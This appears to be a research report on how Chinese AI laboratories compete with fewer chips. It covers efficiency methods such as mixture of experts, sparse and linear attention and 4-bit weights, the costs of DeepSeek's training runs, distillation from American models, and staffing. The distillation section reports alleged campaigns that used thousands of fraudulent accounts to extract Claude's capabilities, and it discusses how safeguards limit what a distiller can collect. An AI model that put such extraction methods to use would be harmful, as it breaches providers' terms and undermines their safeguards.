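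The software used to run a model also affects its score. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes an ExploitBench run in Claude Code that credited the model with anything it achieved in any of three versions of a task. CAISI uses its own set-up for the same benchmark. Both set-ups are defensible, but their scores are not comparable. Testers could run every model twice, once with shared software and once with the software its developer recommends.

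The institutes that are now good at running sealed tests belong to the American and British governments. A Chinese institute could run the same tests on open-weight models using its own machines, and both sides could publish their results task by task. If the results matched, none of the governments could easily dismiss them.

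## How Chinese laboratories build models with less computing power

The top five Chinese developers have about a tenth as much compute as the American leaders, yet by most estimates their best models are less than a year behind. This is partly because they have found ways to reach a given quality with less arithmetic and less memory. They describe many of these methods in technical reports, so outsiders can estimate how much each one saves and how much it reduces quality. The laboratories make most of the measurements themselves, usually by comparing a new model with their own previous one.

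### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture of experts divides most of the network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, the router scores how well each expert suits the current token and sends the token to the highest-scoring experts. The model also has shared experts, which process every token.

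V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training it therefore took about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. A dense model of that size would probably be better than V3, so the saving is smaller when V3 is fairly compared with a dense model of equal quality, which would have between 37 billion and 671 billion parameters.

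Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips holding them sit idle. Developers used to discourage this with a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much their output counts.

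The design requires a lot of communication between chips as well as enough memory to hold all the experts, because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips. DeepSeek reduced the communication delay in V4 by dividing the experts into groups, so that the chips work on one group while they fetch data for the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

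The report also gives the connection speed needed. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte a second of bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion operations a second, so a chip with the H100's rated 8-bit speed would need about 320 gigabytes a second. A faster link would hardly help. This is useful in China because the H800, the Nvidia chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, has the H100's processing speed but slower connections.

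### Sparse attention in DeepSeek's models

Attention is the part of a language model that finds relevant information earlier in the text. For each new token, the model scores all the previous tokens and draws most heavily on the highest-scoring ones. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. The model also stores a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, which takes up more memory as the text gets longer. These computing and memory demands have become more important as models work through long programming projects and write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

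DeepSeek used sparse attention in V3.2 to reduce computation. A small component called the lightning indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. For the last token of a 128,000-token text, the main attention makes about 64 times fewer comparisons. The overall saving is smaller because the indexer still has to score every earlier token, although it does so with much less arithmetic.

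*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model. Engineers first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to imitate the full attention's scores. They then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so this second stage took about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 6 per cent of the original V3 training run.

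DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality in the sparse model compared with the previous version, V3.1-Terminus. The two models had similar ratings on Arena, and the sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning about long documents. However, it had also received more training, which could have hidden a small loss.

Computation can be reduced only so far. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports tests of cutting back V3.2's indexer as well. Cutting it to an eighth caused no statistically clear loss on any of three long-text benchmarks. Cutting it to a thirty-second lowered the score on the hardest of them, LongBench v2, by about 30 points, though retraining reduced the loss to 5 points.

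In V4, DeepSeek also compressed the cache itself. Some layers merge each small group of tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries. Others merge much larger groups and use all the resulting entries. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed, since they usually matter most. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache. These savings are specific to very long texts, because with a short prompt attention accounts for little of the work, and V4-Pro uses more active parameters than V3.2.

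### Linear attention in Kimi Linear and K3

Moonshot instead replaced the growing cache with a fixed-size memory in most layers of its recent models, so each new token takes the same amount of computation in those layers however long the text is. Moonshot introduced its version, Kimi Delta Attention, in 2025 in Kimi Linear, a small model with 48 billion parameters, and then used it in K3.

The memory is a table of numbers, M. Each token supplies a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the information to store under it. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update, which in simpler notation is

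M_new = MD + β(v − MDk)kᵀ

The model first fades the old memory by multiplying it by D. It then looks up what the faded memory holds under the new key (MDk) and stores the difference between that and the new value. The number β controls how strongly it writes. An earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, faded the whole table at one rate. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate for each feature of the key, so it can forget some kinds of information quickly and keep others for a long time.

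A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a million-token text, so Moonshot keeps full attention in about one layer out of four. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found from K3's published configuration that 69 layers use linear attention and 24 use full attention. Its cache is about 74 per cent smaller than if all 93 layers used full attention. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear scored higher on its benchmarks than a full-attention model given the same training, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of text. That result may not hold for K3, which is 58 times as large, and training a matched full-attention version to compare it with would be very expensive.

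Making the method run well on chips took more work. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on Moonshot's technical report, explains one of the fixes. Part of the calculation divides by the accumulated fading, which can be so close to zero that the answer is too large for a 16-bit number. Kimi Linear avoided this by doing some of the work on slower parts of the chip. K3 instead limits how much the memory can fade to a factor of e⁵ per token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the result then stays below e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which fits in a 16-bit number, so all the work can run on the chip's fastest units.

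Chinese laboratories also save compute by accepting slightly worse models. Moonshot's K2 has 64 attention heads, which are sets of attention calculations that run in parallel, while DeepSeek-V3 has 128. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), doubling K2's heads would have increased the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token text by 83 per cent, but reduced its prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent.

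### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Language models traditionally use 16 bits for each number. Using 8 bits halves the memory and lets many chips do about twice as many operations a second, but it makes each number less exact. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, keeping more bits for the most sensitive steps. In trials on smaller models, this method kept prediction error within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

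Moonshot AI stores K3's weights in a 4-bit format, in which the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, the format gives each small group of weights a shared scale. Rounding a finished model this coarsely can damage it, so Moonshot also rounds the weights during the later stages of training, and the model learns parameters that still work after rounding. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that this rounding begins with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

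V4 also stores each of its experts' weights in 4 bits, which saves memory and data traffic. This doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With about six operations per active parameter and token, that comes to

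6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This makes it possible to check DeepSeek's claim. Its table of costs has three entries:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

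Dividing the operations by the pre-training time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's rated 16-bit speed. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for H800s in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. V3 is at the top of that range, but it used 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster, so the claim is plausible for the run it describes.

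DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts at earlier designs, although the final run went smoothly. Buying the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's cluster would cost about $60 million, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

The $10,000 for post-training is also misleading on its own. It covers 5,000 chip-hours, which evidently don't include the work of making the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate. Post-training has since become far more expensive, rising from about 0.2 per cent of the pre-training cost for V3 to more than 10 per cent for V3.2.

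Denain and Wu give a better idea of what the missing research costs. They compared the cost of final training runs with each company's total spending on compute for research and development, using prospectuses from MiniMax and Zhipu and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
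| Zhipu, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's share was in this range, a final run costing $5.6 million would imply total compute spending of $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek may have been unusual, so this is only a rough guide. But the table also shows a real difference between the countries. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs alone, roughly 15 times as much as MiniMax.

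### The models of 2026

Chinese training runs have grown since V3, as estimates by the same rule show:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
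| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 104 billion | Assumed: 15.5–33 trillion | 1–2 × 10²⁵ |

The rule leaves out post-training and most of the attention computation, so the true totals are higher. The range for K3 assumes that Moonshot trained it on at least as many tokens as K2 and no more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

The American figures are much less certain because the companies don't publish parameter or token counts. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is at least 30 times as many as V3, released two months earlier, and ten times as many as V4-Pro, released 14 months later. Grok-3 may not be typical of American models, and the estimate doesn't cover the newest ones.

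A company with few chips can still do a training run the size of V4-Pro's. 10,000 H100s, each performing a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could finish it in about four weeks. Pilz and Khan estimate that DeepSeek will have the equivalent of 35,000 B300s at the end of 2026, which is several times that much computing power. The chip shortage probably hinders the experiments before the run, the reinforcement learning after it and the service to customers more than the run itself.

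**DeepSeek V4 and V4.1-Flash.** Besides compressing attention, DeepSeek changed how information moves between V4's layers. In a normal network, each layer adds its output to a single main stream of data. V4 has several parallel streams and learns how to mix them. Earlier networks of this kind tended to become unstable because the signal could grow from layer to layer. DeepSeek prevents this by making every row and column of the mixing table add up to 1.

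DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is designed for programs that read far more than they write. It uses half as many parameters to read a token as to write one, because most of a prompt skips the full calculation in the second half of the network. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes layers that share one cache instead of each keeping its own. The model has another 196 billion parameters in a component called Engram, which looks up stored information instead of recalculating it. DeepSeek reports better results from this model than from V4-Pro, so it has cut running costs substantially within a few months. Training may not have become cheaper, because DeepSeek used more reinforcement learning.

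Kimi K3 is an attempt to make models larger as well as more efficient. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). About half of these are in parts of the network that work on every token. The rest, about 50 billion, are in the 16 experts that the router chooses from 896 for each token. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.

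Moonshot says K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. This appears to mean that K2's methods would need 2.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. Some of the improvement comes from letting each layer retrieve information from much earlier layers. This information would otherwise fade as it passed through the model's 93 layers. Moonshot also refined DeepSeek's method of balancing work among the experts. It calculates the adjustments from the spread of the router's scores instead of changing them by a fixed amount each time.

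**The GLM-5 series.** Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which makes it similar in size to DeepSeek's V3. Zhipu also adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for the model, a good example of what Kai-Fu Lee means by Chinese companies learning from each other. The latest version, GLM-5.4, has a looped design that saves memory but not arithmetic, because the chips repeat the calculation on every pass. An estimate of its computing needs based on parameter count alone would therefore be too low.

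For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek uses a method called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. This method doesn't need the second large model that older methods often used to predict how good an answer should be. DeepSeek also had V3.2 help create its own practice tasks, such as planning a trip under a complicated set of rules. The team looked for tasks that were hard to solve but easy for a program to check, and kept 4,417.

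For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Moonshot did much the same for K3 with nine specialists, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort.

### Whether better methods make up for fewer chips

What a laboratory can achieve depends roughly on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's compute would need methods ten times as efficient to match it. Moonshot's figure of 2.5 times is K3's improvement over the company's own model from a year earlier. It doesn't measure how K3 compares with American models of July 2026, whose developers had also spent the year improving their methods.

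Published methods are also available to everyone. If both sides double their efficiency by using the same technique, the American lead in effective compute is still ten to one. If American laboratories had nothing as good as Moonshot's methods and took six months to adopt them, Moonshot would gain a temporary advantage of about 1.6 times, assuming that efficiency grows 2.5 times a year. That would be useful but much smaller than the tenfold American lead.

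Ideas move in both directions between China and the United States. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States published Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that helps a model learn more from the same number of tokens. Moonshot then modified it to keep it stable in a very large model, and trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek used Muon in V4. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American developer, cites both Muon and Moonshot's work, although this doesn't prove that Arcee used either. American companies also build sparse, low-precision models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a mixture of experts with 4-bit weights and activates only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters.

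The leading American laboratories can read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports but publish much less about their own models. They may already have equivalent or better methods, so the public record probably makes Chinese laboratories look more inventive relative to American ones than they are.

The argument that scarcity helps still has some merit. An American company with a slow program can often buy more chips, while a Chinese company may be unable to get them at any price, so it has more reason to spend months rewriting its software. Some of the resulting methods are also most useful on weak hardware. For example, hiding the delay caused by slow connections recovers performance that a company with fast connections never lost. American laboratories gain less from copying such methods, so these methods narrow the gap.

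American companies have strong reasons to be efficient too. A company that spends billions of dollars on compute saves far more from a 10 per cent improvement than DeepSeek does. It can also test more ideas, and at larger scales, before choosing one. A shortage of compute encourages engineers to look for savings, but it limits the experiments they can run to find out which ones work.

Two of the Chinese laboratories that have achieved the most through efficient design have concluded that they also need larger training runs. DeepSeek wrote that V3.2 had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and planned to fix this with more pre-training. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that open models in general have improved mainly through post-training and longer reasoning while staying at around a trillion parameters,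 and that they will fall further behind unless they also grow.

A model that needs less computing power per token can also need more tokens. On Codeforces, a set of programming contests, a version of DeepSeek's V3.2 with fewer limits on its reasoning got almost the same rating as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 2701 against 2708, but used 77,000 tokens per problem against Gemini's 22,000. The standard version of V3.2 used 42,000 and was rated 2386. DeepSeek listed this higher token use among the model's main weaknesses.

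Efficiency has not always led to low prices. Moonshot's K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, didn't offer K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. However, prices are weak evidence about costs, since a company short of chips may charge more to limit demand.

Followers can also save compute by skipping many of the experiments behind a method that an American laboratory has already shown to work. Any such savings would depend on someone else continuing to lead. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but its share falls to about 12 per cent if the training costs exclude its video models, and Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies, the test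 is inconclusive.

### How to compare ability per unit of compute

The most direct way to compare the efficiency of American and Chinese methods would be to train models with each set of methods on the same data, using several amounts of compute, and test them all on the same held-out benchmarks. Researchers could then see how much compute each set needs to reach a given score. Using the same data would prevent the Chinese methods from gaining an unfair advantage through training on American models' outputs.

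If American methods needed ten times as much compute as Chinese methods to reach the same score, China's efficiency would fully offset a tenfold shortage of chips. If they needed twice as much, the effective gap would still be five to one. If they needed less, it would be more than ten to one.

The runs would have to be fairly large, because some methods that help small models don't help large ones. A run of 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train V3, would take roughly 700,000 H100-hours and cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A full comparison would need several such runs, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

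A separate test of running costs should measure the total operations a model needs to finish a task, including those used for reasoning tokens and failed attempts. A low price per token or a small number of active parameters would then count only if it lowered the cost of the finished task.

American laboratories could do the training comparison now, because they know their own designs and the main Chinese ones are public. Chinese laboratories would have to guess at the American designs. An American company could answer most of the question by publishing only the ratio, without revealing its methods.

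## How much Chinese models owe to the outputs of American ones

Chinese laboratories can also make up for a shortage of chips by training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described the evidence that they do this as strong. How much the practice helps is far less certain. American security agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while some people who train language models think losing it would barely slow them down.

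### What a model can learn from another model's answers

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, a weaker model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a stronger one (the teacher) gives to each possible answer. If the teacher gives the right answer a 70 per cent probability and another answer 25 per cent, the student also learns that the second was nearly right. Companies that sell access to closed models don't give customers all these probabilities, so a competitor can only collect written answers and train its own model to predict them token by token.

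Training a model only on another model's written responses loses some of the information in that model's internal calculations. *GenRecal* (2025) compared training with and without access to those calculations, using models that process images and text. Models trained on an open model's internal calculations scored 6 to 7 points higher on average than models trained only on written responses.

A student model can still learn a lot from written answers. It easily picks up the teacher's style, and sometimes its name. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, says he thinks this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude. Worked reasoning is more useful because it gives the student the steps as well as the result. For agent tasks, a record of the teacher's actions shows when to open a file, run a test or go back and fix a mistake.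 The teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and those grades can guide reinforcement learning.

Distillation can't transfer the teacher model's parameters, which a competitor would have to steal as a file of probably several terabytes. Distillation also can't replace most reinforcement learning, because the student model has to practise on its own attempts. A student trained only on a better model's outputs gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Generating the student's attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning, so a laboratory with few chips still has to find enough for this work.

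### Permitted uses and breaches of terms

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics often use commercial models this way without objection. But OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company that trains a rival model on Claude's answers therefore breaches Anthropic's terms.

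It is less clear whether unauthorised distillation also breaks the law. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls didn't cover it. Toner thinks the practice might count as improperly acquiring trade secrets if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

Some Chinese researchers describe their use of American models openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found examples (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show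 that the practice is normal in Chinese research, but they contain little evidence of how companies train their best models.

### What the American companies and agencies allege

According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's API. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, in a memo to a congressional committee, of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). Anthropic made a more detailed accusation later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

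In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the number of exchanges at more than 28.8 million in just over six weeks. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named these four companies and two others, Zhipu and StepFun, in a joint advisory.

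| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported | What the three agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Use of 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
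| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Use of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| StepFun | None reported | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Zhipu | None reported | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies' claims in the table come from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its scale and purpose here. They called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They were more cautious about the Chinese state, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

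Anthropic's best evidence is about who was using Claude and why. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might switch quickly too, but Anthropic also saw highly repetitive requests that concentrated on a few valuable skills. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records with its announcement, so outsiders have to trust its account. Even complete records of what the companies took wouldn't show how much it improved their models.

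Anthropic argues that distillation explains a significant part of Chinese progress, and that rapid progress is therefore not a sign that chip controls have failed. It also has an interest in this conclusion.

### The Chinese replies

When American officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to AsiaOne, they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

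China's Ministry of Commerce was more combative after the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In a statement available in English as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis. It pointed out that Chinese models had come out very soon after American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard because American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

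Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which left Moonshot little time to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and do the work that follows. Lambert thinks those answers probably had no effect on K3. But the agencies also listed 17 other American models, and the timing argument doesn't apply to the older ones.

The charge of a double standard is partly right. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Western start-ups and researchers also increasingly train other models on the outputs of such models. Using a model as its licence allows is different from breaching a contract to train a competitor. But authors, artists and news organisations are suing American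 AI companies, alleging that the companies trained on their work illegally, which makes the companies' own complaints about unauthorised copying awkward.

The accused companies have said much less than their government. None of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. Outsiders therefore have no detailed rebuttal to compare with Anthropic's account.

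### How large the effect is

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much training data the companies could have collected. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. By comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. Under the same assumption, Alibaba would have collected about 290 to 720 billion tokens.

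DeepSeek's share is only 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens. Lambert thought that amount would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and that a small team was probably responsible. But the figure covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, whose memo doesn't seem to have included a comparable count.

The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data from distillation. That is true, but buying the data would probably add little to the total. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000. DeepSeek avoided the much larger cost of developing a model that could write such good answers.

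For the same reason, distillation isn't mainly a way to borrow American chips. If Claude used 100 billion active parameters, a figure assumed for this calculation, generating 400 billion tokens would take about

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) = 8 × 10²² operations

That is less than 1 per cent of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The outputs are valuable because a better model produced them. A weaker model might need many attempts to produce an equally good answer, or might never produce one.

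Experiments on small models show that training on another model's outputs can improve performance greatly or only modestly. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked answers from recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and compared it with the same model trained only on questions and final answers.

| Test | Untrained student | Questions and final answers only | Worked answers from American models |
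|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12–16% |

Training on worked reasoning raised scores greatly on the easier test but only slightly on the harder one. The starting scores were so low that some of the gain probably came from learning how to set out an answer. A large Chinese model can already do that, so it should gain less from the same training.

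A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found that a student's improvement depended more on the teacher's skill at the task than on its size. In one case a model with 235 billion parameters was worse at following instructions than one with 8 billion. Lambert reports that teams building open models have often had trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller one sometimes works best.

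*NebulaExp-8B* describes a method in which a student model writes its own answers while a teacher model guides it. DeepSeek and Moonshot used their own specialist models as teachers for V4 and K3 respectively. As laboratories rely more on this method and on reinforcement learning, answers copied from a competitor should contribute less to the final model.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Millidge, 2026) takes this argument furthest. It describes distilled answers as a convenient starting point for reinforcement learning, which then produces the large gains. The main evidence is an early version of DeepSeek's R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions, though it was less efficient and had some odd habits. This doesn't prove complete independence from American models, because the internet text in a model's pre-training data may already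 contain their answers. Beren Millidge also isn't a neutral observer, since Millidge works at Zyphra, an American AI company that trains on other models' outputs too.

People who have seen more of what the companies do disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor.

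ByteDance provides some evidence for their view. Its model ranked highest among Chinese models on Arena in March 2026, though neither Anthropic nor the three agencies named the company. If distillation were the core of Chinese progress, the most successful companies should generally be those that distilled the most. DeepSeek, which has the smallest count in Anthropic's list, doesn't fit that pattern either. However, ByteDance may have distilled American models without anyone noticing, and it has far more chips than its Chinese rivals.

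On this evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a lot of time on skills that American models learned first, especially agent work and programming. Nobody has shown that it accounts for most of their progress, and there is no good estimate of how many months it has cut from their overall lag.

### Kimi K3's weakness in cyber security

Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench, although it was much closer to them on general tests. The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so a company training on Claude's answers would collect many examples of programming but very few of exploit development. The American models were tested in versions without those safeguards, and a distiller could hardly have collected answers from those versions.

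The explanation is plausible, but it is less convincing because K3 also did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on research-level mathematics, a subject on which American models answer freely. Chinese models generally do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks, such as developing an exploit. Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber security, which needs its own practice tasks and automatic checks.

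Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released only a month after Moonshot announced K3, also counts against the argument. It could build complete software exploits by itself. The agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling Claude too, so safeguards on American models evidently didn't stop an accused company from developing this ability. Zhipu might have got some answers that taught this skill despite the safeguards, but it might equally have trained the skill itself.

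Researchers could test the explanation by giving K3 pairs of tasks of similar length and difficulty, one that Claude normally answers and one that it blocks. If K3 did much worse only on the blocked tasks, that would strengthen the case for distillation. If it did equally badly on both, a general weakness at long tasks would be the better explanation.

### If American companies cut off access

The agencies' account implies that the accused companies would fall further behind, and stay there, if American companies stopped the distillation. Kratsios argued in a White House memo that abilities built on distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chinese companies should fall behind most in new skills, because they would have no good examples to copy.

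Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, concludes in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that they distil because they lack good data. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to hire experts who write and check examples, but China has no comparable industry. Xu thinks one would develop if the laboratories needed it, and expects a "temporary setback" if they could no longer distil American models. Independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would suffer most in the meantime, because laboratories inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba weakens this distinction, because Alibaba has plenty of its own data but is accused of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported.

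Millidge predicts little harm even in the short term, because Chinese laboratories could continue reinforcement learning and pay their own experts for examples. Lambert's analysis suggests that progress would slow when Chinese models enter a field where the Americans are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and change much less elsewhere.

Chinese laboratories will probably keep some access to American models' outputs while American companies sell their best models to the public. Stricter checks also catch legitimate customers. The agencies recommended that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which would give worse answers to anyone wrongly suspected. Companies can show summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, but student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries. Chinese laboratories can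 also learn from each other's open models, including any already trained on American models' answers.

If Chinese companies get less access to American models' outputs, the overall lag between Chinese and American models won't clearly show how much distillation mattered. The new American rule on renting chips abroad takes full effect in February 2027 and could slow the same companies at the same time. A chip shortage should affect most kinds of work, whereas losing American outputs should mainly delay skills that American models have only just acquired. If Chinese models keep picking up those skills as quickly as before, distillation mattered less than Washington thinks.

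## How the laboratories are staffed and run

Moonshot had about 300 employees in the year it released Kimi K3, while OpenAI has thousands. Their research teams differ less in size, because OpenAI also employs people to sell its products, run its computing and deal with governments. Published headcounts also differ in what they cover.

| Laboratory | People | Date | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
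| DeepSeek | About 200 | Early 2025 | Authors of its technical papers |
| ByteDance Seed | About 1,000 | December 2026 | The model division |
| Moonshot | About 300 | Early 2026 | Whole company |
| Zhipu | 883 | June 2025 | Whole company |
| MiniMax | 385 | September 2025 | Whole company |
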